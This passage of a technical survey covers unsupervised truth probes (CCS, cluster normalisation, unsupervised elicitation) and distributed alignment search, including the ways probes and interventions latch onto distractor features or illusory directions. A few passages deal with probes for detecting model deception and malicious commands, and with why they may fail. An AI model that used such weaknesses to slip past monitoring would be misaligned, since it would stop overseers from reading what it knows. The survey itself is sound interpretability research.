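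A more realistic version of the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and included her opinion of the review, again positive or negative at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With the instruction-tuned model, this happened only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Logistic regression trained with labels predicted the sentiment well throughout, so the models' activations still encoded it.

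The probes may not have found what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues note that a direction that tracks whether the word "positive" or "negative" matches its earlier appearance would give the same result. Either way, the direction satisfied the criterion without tracking the truth about the review.

They also tried a subtler prompt, in which Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company. The task was to name the topic of a new text before Alice had given any answer. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies, while most of them did well on other topics. PCA mostly gave the correct topic.

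### Repairs

The word "Banana" can mislead a probe even though it appears in both halves of the pair and should cancel out. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that this happens because models also represent combinations of features, such as "Banana" together with "positive", along separate directions.

Suppose that changing the label from "negative" to "positive" moves the activation vector by (4, 1) in Banana prompts and by (4, −1) in Shed prompts. Normalisation over the whole dataset removes the average shift, (4, 0), and leaves (0, 1) for Banana and (0, −1) for Shed. A probe can use this remaining difference to give consistent, confident answers, but they are useless because they depend on which word is in the prompt, not on whether the label is correct. If the researcher normalises the two groups separately, this difference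 is removed too.

Cluster normalisation does this without knowing the groups in advance. Laurito and colleagues average the two activation vectors in each pair, cluster the averages, and normalise each cluster separately. Every pair has one true half and one false half, so truth should cancel out of the average. The clusters then shouldn't form around truth, and normalisation shouldn't remove the truth feature.

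On Mistral-7B with random words added, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and of PCA from 51% to 81%. Logistic regression with labels reached 94%. With Alice's opinion added, the accuracy of CCS rose from 56% to 77%, but that of PCA rose only from 68% to 69%. Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues had, and they could not reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice on any of the three models they tested.

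Cluster normalisation doesn't make CCS less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On a set of tricky factual claims, CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. With cluster normalisation, the figures were 65% and 76%. If the direction represented only the factual information stored in the model, mentioning a professor shouldn't change the accuracy.

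Fry and colleagues replaced the CCS loss with a trade-off between two quantities measured along the candidate direction. The distance between the two halves of each pair should be large, and the distance of their midpoint from zero should be small. This method had an average accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 71.1% for CCS and 73.1% for PCA. But they used labels to set the balance between the two quantities, so part of the gain may come from the labels.

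Schouten and Bloem removed the dependence on random seeds. In one version of their method, they look for the unit vector $w$ that makes

$$\sum_i (w \cdot h_i^+)(w \cdot h_i^-)$$

as negative as possible. Each product is negative when the two halves of a pair project to opposite sides of zero. Linear algebra gives the exact answer as an eigenvector of a matrix, so there is no gradient descent and no starting point to choose. It also gives a ranked list of further directions, with a number showing how strongly the pairs contrast along each one.

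Researchers can use this list to see whether a dataset contains more than one candidate for the truth direction. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, two directions stood out. The stronger one tracked whether the proposed cause or effect was pleasant, and the other predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run. Researchers still need labels or human inspection to decide which candidate represents truth.

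Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searched for a set of labels instead of a direction. Their algorithm starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time. It favours sets in which the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other. On a dataset of common misconceptions, the method worked better with the larger of two Llama models. Training on its labels worked about as well as training on the true ones with the 70-billion-parameter model, and moderately worse with the 8-billion one. But when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing in what the model had learned about good poems favoured the sun.

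Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods on harder data. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem, and added a professor's answer that agreed with one of them at random. Most methods' scores fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution lowered most methods' scores by less than five points, and changing its tense lowered them by less than two. These results fit the idea that the loss depends on how prominent the feature is. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve results on the problems with the professor's answer.

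Canavan and colleagues also found problems without planting anything. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. CCS and PCA also did much worse when all the training examples were correct solutions than when the set was balanced, and a researcher without labels can't check the balance. Canavan and colleagues worry most that such failures would go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no answers to compare with.

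### Why richer models make the choice harder

Farquhar and colleagues' proof applies to networks of any size. A larger model may represent truth more clearly, which helps the search, but it may also represent more things that behave like truth. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. These beliefs all obey the negation rule, since someone who believes a statement will usually reject its negation. Extra rules, such as ones for "and" and "or", don't solve the problem, because a coherent speaker's opinions follow them too.

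In 2022, a year before the proof, Burns suggested that a model may have only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Even if it were, researchers would need questions on which the features give different answers, and would have to know which answers were right. The hardest feature to rule out would be the one that represents what well-informed people believe, because it differs from the truth mainly on questions people can't answer.

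Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, give some evidence on how speakers' opinions affect a truth direction. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and scored statements with probes trained on labelled facts. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning the model on a character added only 0.05 to the scores of falsehoods that the character would have believed. This small effect is encouraging for directions found with labels, but for all 15 characters, those falsehoods fared better in the scores than other falsehoods on the same topics, so the character's opinions do have some effect. The experiment doesn't show which direction a search without labels would have chosen.

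The most reliable remedy so far is to use some labels. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled number comparisons and used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. Its AUC was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 in the 8B version. No unlabelled method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) repairs truth probes by adding labelled examples of deception to their training data, but offers no way to identify a truth probe without them. Such examples may not exist for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

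## Directions chosen for their effect on the output

A probe can find information that the network never uses, and a search without labels can find any property that satisfies the rule. Another method includes the network's output in the loss. The researcher predicts how the output should change when one part of an activation vector changes, then uses gradient descent to search for a part that has the predicted effect.

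### Interchange interventions and hypothesised algorithms

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and stores some of its activations. Then the researcher runs it on the base, replaces the same activations with the stored values, and computes the remaining layers. Whole-state patching replaces an entire activation vector this way. To find a feature direction, the researcher has to exchange a smaller part of the vector and leave the rest at its base values.

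The prediction comes from a hypothesised algorithm, a short program that solves the same task using named intermediate variables. For the logical AND of two inputs, the program might copy the first input into a variable $V_1$ and the second into $V_2$, and return "true" if both are true. The researcher can make the same exchange in the program, taking $V_1$ from the source and $V_2$ from the base. If part of the network plays the role of $V_1$, exchanging that part should give the same answer as exchanging $V_1$ in the program.

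Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of exchanges for which the two answers agree. Over $n$ pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{network}_{b \leftarrow s}(b) = \text{algorithm}_{b \leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

where $b \leftarrow s$ marks the exchange and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise.

Early work tested many groups of neurons to find a separate group for each variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a very small network to show how this approach can fail.

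### A network turned by 20 degrees

The network computes AND for inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons and no nonlinear function:

$$h_1 = \cos 20^\circ\, x_1 - \sin 20^\circ\, x_2, \qquad h_2 = \sin 20^\circ\, x_1 + \cos 20^\circ\, x_2, \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

The answer is "true" if $o$ is positive. The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees, and the network gets all four inputs right.

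If the base is [0, 1] and the source is [1, 1], taking $V_1$ from the source and $V_2$ from the base makes both variables true, so the algorithm returns "true".

| Run | Hidden layer $(h_1, h_2)$ | Output $o$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base [0, 1] | (−0.34, 0.94) | −1.20 | false |
| Source [1, 1] | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | true |
| Base, with $h_1$ from the source | (0.60, 0.94) | −0.26 | false |
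| Base, with the first rotated coordinate from the source | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | true |

Exchanging the first neuron gives the wrong answer because $h_1$ depends on both inputs. The rotated coordinates undo the turn:

$$y_1 = \cos 20^\circ\, h_1 + \sin 20^\circ\, h_2 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = -\sin 20^\circ\, h_1 + \cos 20^\circ\, h_2 = x_2$$

In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's $y_1$ with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives the hidden layer in the last row. The feature direction for $V_1$ is therefore (0.94, 0.34), which does not lie along either neuron's axis.

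The first neuron fails on only one of the 16 possible pairs, the one in the table, so its IIA is already 94%. A network that answered "false" after every exchange would score 75%, because the algorithm returns "true" for only four pairs. An IIA therefore means little without knowing the score for a useless exchange on the same pairs.

### Distributed alignment search

In a real network nobody knows the angle. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it:

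1. Choose a layer, a position and a number $k$ of coordinates for the variable, and start with some rotation $R$.
2. Run the frozen network on a base and a source, and record the activation vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$.
3. Rotate both vectors.
4. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
5. Rotate the result back and let the later layers compute the output.
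6. Compare this output with the algorithm's answer, using a cross-entropy loss like the one for probes.
7. Pass the gradient back through the frozen layers, update $R$ and repeat with other pairs.

If $k = 1$, steps 3 to 5 come down to one line, where $v$ is the learned direction:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \big[\,v \cdot (h_s - h_b)\,\big]\,v$$

The base vector gets the source's projection on $v$ and keeps everything else.

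In the AND network, the search for $V_1$ has only one number to learn, the angle of $v$. For the pair in the table, the output rises from −0.26 at 0 degrees to −0.06 at 10, 0.08 at 20 and 0.14 at 30, so training on this pair alone would move $v$ past the correct angle. Other pairs counteract this. With base [1, 1] and source [1, 0], the answer should stay "true", but the output drops to −0.16 at 30 degrees. A good training set therefore needs exchanges that should leave the answer unchanged as well as exchanges that should change it.

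Every angle between 14 and 23 degrees gets all 16 pairs right. Even a perfect IIA can leave some doubt about the exact direction.

### Equality and entailment in small networks

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to hierarchical equality, a task from psychology. The input is four objects $w, x, y, z$, and the answer is "true" if $w = x$ and $y = z$ are both true or both false. The natural algorithm evaluates the two equalities and then compares the results. They trained a three-layer network on this task, with random vectors as objects, until it was perfect on vectors that were not in its training data.

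In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100% with eight rotated coordinates for each equality, and 97% with two. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. An alternative algorithm that also solves the task, but stores only the identity of the first object, scored between 49% and 55%. By the third layer, the IIA for the two equalities had dropped to about 50%, perhaps because the network had already combined them into an answer.

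These figures are the best of three runs on the training pairs, but the gap between the two algorithms is large, and DAS had the same freedom to fit both.

For the second task, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The first sentence implies the second if the word in the second sentence is more general, and "not" reverses the relation. At layer 9, DAS found two 256-dimensional subspaces with an IIA of 100%, one for the presence of "not" and one for whether the first word entails the second.

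They then kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one to find a smaller part of the entailment subspace that held only the identity of a word. This reached an IIA of up to 98%, so the subspace was storing the two words side by side, and later layers could work out the relation from them. The same test on the equality network gave about 51%, so that network had computed the relation and discarded the objects' identities.

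An IIA of 100% can therefore mean either that a subspace holds the variable or that it holds all the quantities needed to compute it. The researchers could distinguish these cases with the second rotation because they knew which quantities to look for. For a more abstract variable in a large model, there are many more possible quantities to check.

They also ran DAS on untrained networks that solved the equality task no better than chance. In small networks, no rotation raised the IIA. But when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, the IIA rose because the search could exploit the large amount of random structure.

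### Alpaca and the price-tagging task

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended DAS from networks of this kind to Alpaca, a version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters tuned to follow instructions. One obstacle was that each search used a fixed $k$, so for a vector with 1,024 dimensions, a thorough researcher would have to repeat the whole search for every $k$ from 1 to 1,024.

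Their extension, Boundless DAS, learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. Each variable gets a block of rotated coordinates with boundaries $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$, and a mask says how much of coordinate $i$ comes from the source:

$$M_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_j}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the CCS probe, and training lowers the temperature $\beta$ from 50 to 0.1. If the block runs from 0 to 200, then at the start of training coordinate 100 takes about 78% of its value from the source, and coordinate 300, outside the block, takes 12%. At the end of training the shares are 100% and 0%. The soft edges let gradient descent move the boundaries, which it couldn't do if each coordinate were either in or out.

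The task was to say "yes" only if a price lies between two bounds, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca got 85% right. Wu and colleagues wrote four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so accuracy alone could not distinguish them.

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | IIA with a random rotation (approx.) | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.50 | 0.90 |
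| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point between the bounds | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds, stored together | 0.60 | 0.72 |

One of their pairs shows why the exchange is a demanding test. The base input has a price of 1.50 dollars with bounds of 2.50 and 7.50, and the source input has a price of 9.50 dollars with bounds of 3.50 and 8.50. Both answers are "no", but the source price is above its lower bound. If that fact is moved into the base run, the base price counts as above its lower bound too, and since it is also below the upper bound, the algorithm returns "yes", whereas copying the source's answer would give "no".

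The two boundary algorithms score far above their baselines, and the other two score only slightly above theirs. At one location in layer 10, replacing the learned rotation with a random one cut the IIA for the left-and-right algorithm from 0.83 to 0.53. Where the search succeeded, each variable needed only 5–10% of the dimensions.

The directions also worked on new prompts. Wu and colleagues trained on one pair of bounds, tested on another, and measured IIAs of 0.94 and 0.95. IIA was 0.83 when the prompt started with irrelevant sentences, such as "Beans in my boots?", and also when it asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

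These transfer tests were the best protection against overfitting. Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69% on a LLaMA-7B with random weights, about the same as always giving the most frequent answer, but 0% in every transfer test. Wu and colleagues expect very large models to be more prone to such accidental structure.

### Cost

Alpaca's activation vectors have 4,096 entries, so the rotation is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16.8 million parameters. Training a rotation on 20,000 examples took about an hour and a half on one A100 GPU. The full set of experiments covered seven of the model's 32 layers, many tokens and three random seeds, and took about two weeks on 16 A100s.

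The rotation matrix grows with the square of the vector's length. For Bloom, a model with 176 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues calculated that the matrix would have 205 million parameters, which they judged feasible for one token at a time. Rotating ten of Alpaca's tokens together would require 1.6 billion parameters, more than they could fit on a GPU.

Later work, such as *RAVEL* (2024) and *MIB* (2025), needs less computation for the search because it learns only the $k$ directions it exchanges. Learning sixteen directions in Alpaca would require about 66,000 parameters. The researcher has to choose $k$ by hand again, but computing power is no longer the main obstacle.

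### What did not scale

A person still has to write the algorithm before the search begins. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a low IIA can mean that the network works differently, that it stores the variable in a non-linear way, or that nobody thought of the right algorithm. The task was also narrow. They tried mathematics, logic and code with several models of the time, but mostly struggled to find multi-step problems that the models could solve.

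Models have since become much better at such problems, but the method can still fail when the model is capable and the algorithm is a textbook one. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in Olmo-3-7B, where the natural variable is the carry. Linear probes could read the carry from the activations. Dalton then used Boundless DAS to flip the carry in problems where this should change exactly one digit of the answer. On 64 new pairs, the model gave the predicted number 1.6% of the time at an early stage of its post-training and 12.5% at the final stage.

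Part of the contrast with Alpaca comes from the test, because a guess at a yes-or-no answer is right half the time, while a guess at a whole number is almost never right. Dalton also does not separate the possible causes of the failure. The model may spread the carry over many places, the search may have covered the wrong places, or the model may not add with carries at all.

Conversely, a direction computed from labels can affect the output no more than a random direction does. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) looked for what in Qwen2.5-3B determines which setting a question refers to, such as the world of a painting, and therefore which colour the model gives. Exchanging the component along the difference of means redirected the answer in 58% of cases, the same as for a random direction. One direction from DAS redirected it in 88% of cases, and a four-dimensional subspace in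 100%.

A model may also use different methods for different inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested several algorithms for adding three numbers on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. In many middle layers, several algorithms each fitted some of the inputs, so the paper combined them into one that switches between methods. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) addresses the same problem. After a DAS search, it links two inputs if exchanges between them work in both directions, then looks for densely linked groups. The algorithm doesn't explain the inputs outside these groups.

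Two algorithms can also fit the same model well, as both boundary algorithms did on Alpaca, so a good fit for one is weak evidence against the others unless the researcher tests them too.

### Attempts to automate the search

Boundless DAS automated the choice of subspace size, and *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automated the choice of tokens. *HyperDAS* trains a hypernetwork, a network whose output configures the intervention on another network. The hypernetwork takes as input a description such as "the country of a city" and the activations of Llama 3 8B on a base ("Vienna is in") and a source ("I love Paris"). It then picks the tokens to exchange, here the end of "Vienna" and "Paris". To build the subspace, it outputs a vector and reflects a fixed set of directions in the plane perpendicular to that vector, which keeps the directions at right angles to each other. If the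 exchange works, Llama completes "Vienna is in" with "France".

Sun and colleagues scored the method on how often the exchange changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves other attributes unchanged. The average was 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for a version of DAS that always uses the last token of the name. One epoch of training took 2.4 times as much computation, but for 23 attributes together the method needed less memory (68 gigabytes, compared with 110) because one hypernetwork serves them all.

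A more powerful search also has more ways to score well without finding a subspace for the target attribute. The hypernetwork could do this by detecting whether the question was about that attribute and not intervening if it wasn't, so Sun and colleagues hid that part of the prompt from it. In late layers, the hypernetwork often selected punctuation tokens that were not previously known to store attributes.

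A stricter version had to treat the base and the source alike when choosing tokens, on the reasoning that a concept should be read from and written to the same location. It averaged 76.9% when trained separately for each type of entity and 54.8% when one model covered all five types. An exchange that did nothing would score about 50%, since it would leave every other attribute unchanged. Much of the gain may therefore come from being able to read in one place and write in another, which is closer to steering the model than to locating a concept in it.

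HyperDAS still needs the right answer for every exchange. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out that DAS uses only the hypothesised algorithm's answers, not its inner workings. They ask the researcher for a simpler input, consisting of a list of possible answers and a rule for how an exchange should affect them.

For example, suppose the base input is a multiple-choice question with options labelled X, C, P and A, and the second option is correct. The variable is the position of the correct option, the list is the four labels in order, and the rule is that the base takes the source's position. If the source's fourth option is correct, the model should answer "A", whatever label the source used. The method gets the source's position from the model's probabilities for the four labels, so the researcher needs neither an algorithm nor an answer key.

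On models with up to 8 billion parameters, this method worked about as well as DAS when both had the same data and training budget. It also reproduced the model's mistakes more often. Muratore and Mathis tested this with school science questions, using source questions that Gemma 2 2B had answered wrongly. After the exchange, the model gave the source's wrong answer to the base question in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. The model's own answers are the better training target for finding out what it computes.

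Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that the variables were easy to describe in this way. For the carry in addition, the list is the sum with the carry and the sum without it, so the researcher has to solve the problem to write the list. It is hard to say what the list would be for a variable such as "the model expects this plan to fail".

### The largest models

The DAS results described so far all come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how models represent whether an answer is correct, ran DAS on only five models, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, because it required more computation than the alternative. In all five models, the effect on the output was largest with between one and five dimensions.

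In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) used a larger set of fourteen models to test whether the training objective inflates the effects of learned directions.

Researchers have applied interchange interventions without DAS to much larger models. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used them on Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. According to the paper's hand-written algorithm, the model first determines whether the answer is the first or second drink, and only later looks up the drink's name.

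Suppose the answer is "coffee" in the base, the second drink in its story, and "tea" in the source, the first drink in its own. If the model uses this algorithm, exchanging the position should make it answer "beer", the first drink in the base story, even though that answers neither question. In the 70-billion-parameter model, exchanging activations at layers between 34 and 52 consistently had this effect. After layer 56, the same exchange gave "tea", so by then the model had already looked up the drink's name.

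Prakash and colleagues computed a fixed set of directions from the activations by singular value decomposition, rather than learning a rotation as DAS does, and used gradient descent only to choose which directions to exchange. This search is much smaller than that of DAS, and the subspaces it found worked as well as the whole vector in these tests. The tests used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, all built from the same template, and people had again written the algorithm.

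## What a large learned effect does and does not show

Exchanging a direction found by DAS may change a network's output as an algorithm predicts even if the network never uses that direction on its own. DAS uses gradient descent to search for a direction that produces this change, so the change is weaker evidence that the network uses the direction for the algorithm's variable than it would be without the search.

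### A direction made from two idle parts

Exchanging values along a direction can change the output only if the base and source vectors differ along it and later layers respond to it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts. One part, called disconnected, differs between the inputs, but no later layer responds to it. The other, called dormant, has the same value on all ordinary inputs, but later layers would respond if it changed.

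Two dimensions are enough to see this. Suppose the output is simply the second entry of the activation vector, the base gives $h_b = (-1, 0)$ and the source gives $h_s = (1, 0)$. The first entry is disconnected and the second is dormant. Whole-state patching leaves the output at 0, and so does exchanging either entry alone. But along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the exchange gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + [\,v \cdot (h_s - h_b)\,]\,v = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (0, 1)$$

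and the output rises to 1. The difference in the disconnected entry has pushed the dormant one to a value that neither input produces.

Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 Small. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom met at the park, and Tom handed a ball to", where the answer is "Anna". According to an earlier analysis, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The same analysis found no significant contribution from the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the two groups. This MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected.

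They used DAS to find a direction for the position of the names, once in this MLP and once in the residual stream. The table shows what share of the model's preference for the right name (in log odds) each exchange removed, and how often the model then gave the wrong name.

| What the exchange replaces | Preference removed (%) | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden vector of the MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
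| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual-stream vector | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |

Exchanging the whole MLP vector slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but exchanging only one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, although exchanging the disconnected part alone did nothing. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that the MLP really carries the position signal in two subspaces that normally cancel, because by their argument such a direction should exist in every MLP layer between two components that pass a feature along. After further checks, they consider the direction in the residual stream faithful to the model's computation.

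Earlier work found that a small change to an MLP's weights can overwrite a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, even in a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact. The same algebra may explain why. Exchanging one direction in the MLP is roughly equivalent to a weight change of this kind, so the edit could work by activating a normally dormant route.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the part of a vector that varies with the input will generally overlap with the part that later layers ignore, so even a good direction can contain a disconnected part.

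Their example is a toy network from the original paper, which turns a number $x$ into the hidden vector $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which is $x$ again. The third unit carries the signal, and everyone agrees that its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, is correct. Removing the disconnected part of this direction, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, an exchange along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

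This objection depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Rescaled to length one, the remainder of the correct direction gives 5 again, but so does that of the illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, because both remainders point the same way. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the correct one 20%. The test is therefore useless in this network, whose output is a single number. Makelov and colleagues called the distinction artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer can turn the illusory direction into the correct one. In GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions, the test can tell directions apart.

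Wu and colleagues also consider the MLP result too weak to need explaining. The direction switched 4.2% of the answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, whereas they had measured an IIA of around 85% on Alpaca. Log odds can also exaggerate small changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log odds fall by half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended log odds because several components often contribute to the same task, and three directions of this strength together would switch the answer. The criticism seems right for the experiments on facts, where Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained on one pair only has to produce the source's answer for that pair, so the training does not favor directions that would work for other facts.

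Both groups found the same strong direction in the residual stream and almost nothing in the MLP as measured by IIA, so they disagree mainly about what counts as an explanation. For Wu and colleagues, a well-supported case of a dormant route would be evidence of "latent causal structure", a fact about what the network can do. This is reasonable to study, but a researcher who wants to know how the network computes its answers on ordinary inputs has to exclude such routes, because the network doesn't use them there.

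### Any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

DAS rotates the activation vector before the exchange and rotates it back afterwards. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if any invertible map $\phi$ may replace the rotation. They prove that a perfect map then exists between a network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

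- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs give the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer:

1. Only countably many activation vectors occur at a layer. Choose $\phi$ so that each coordinate has a different value for every one of them. A single coordinate then identifies the whole input, and so determines the value of any variable in the algorithm.
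2. An exchange mixes coordinates from different inputs. The mixture still contains enough information to work out the algorithm's answer.
3. Choose the inverse map so that it sends each mixture to an unused activation vector from which the remaining layers produce that answer. There are uncountably many such vectors and only countably many mixtures, so a free one always exists.

The IIA is 100% by construction. The map is in effect a lookup table that contains the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent can find such a map.

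A learned map can often align a network with an algorithm even when the network cannot do the task. One study trained invertible neural networks as maps on four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), and the algorithm had one variable for the order of the names. When the models had random weights and could not do the task, the maps still reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% at all four sizes. After training, only the two larger models had learned the task, but the method also found alignments in the two smaller ones, with somewhat lower IIA.

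The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every step, including those before the model began to learn. Simpler non-linear maps reached that level only later in training. Linear maps came close to it only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance. On the hierarchical equality task, non-linear maps also removed the drop in IIA at the third layer. That drop had suggested that the network had already combined the two equalities by then.

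A stricter test restores some of the difference between trained and random models. When the test sentences used names that were absent from the map's training data, the non-linear map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it was still perfect, and the linear map did reasonably well. Boundless DAS had failed in the same way on a LLaMA with random weights. Testing on new material is therefore a useful safeguard, but how much it protects depends on what the researcher changes between the training and test data.

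A high IIA from a flexible map, then, may reflect what the map has learned. It is stronger evidence when the map is a rotation, which can't rearrange activation vectors arbitrarily, but this assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. If it doesn't, a rotation may miss a variable that the network uses, and a more flexible map may succeed whether or not the network uses it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between the two. They lean towards linear maps because IIA with these maps follows the model's performance, but say they can't justify this intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

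### Parts that do more than the whole

In the table for GPT-2, the DAS direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole vector that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why and argue that the excess is not stronger evidence. They use whole-state patching as their reference because it involves no learning.

Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the change from base to source, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation vector. The output here is the log odds of the source's answer over the base's. To first order, meaning that we treat the later layers as linear over this change, exchanging along a unit vector $d$ has the effect

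$$e(d) \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

The second factor is how far the exchange moves the vector along $d$, and the first is how strongly the output responds. If $d_1, \dots, d_D$ are perpendicular and fill the space, then

$$\sum_j e(d_j) \approx w \cdot \Delta$$

which is the effect of whole-state patching. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together move the output back.

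Take $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching along $(1, 0)$, the direction in which the input changes the vector. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction gives a larger effect than whole-state patching only because it also moves the vector by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the input doesn't change. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and the new $w$ still has an effect of 0.5. This is the dormant route described by Makelov and colleagues.

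When all pairs of inputs share one readout direction, the largest possible effect depends only on the angle $\theta$ between that direction and the average change:

$$\frac{\text{largest effect}}{\text{effect of the whole}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle at the last layer on tasks with two possible answers and found a median of 79.7 degrees. At that angle, one direction can have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole vector.

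### The role of the training objective

Whether the search finds a larger effect than whole-state patching depends on the loss. Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the model gives the source's answer with certainty. The model is usually less certain than that on the source input itself, so cross-entropy can keep falling as the effect grows past that level. A squared error with the effect of whole-state patching as its target is lowest when the learned effect matches it, so it doesn't favor a larger one.

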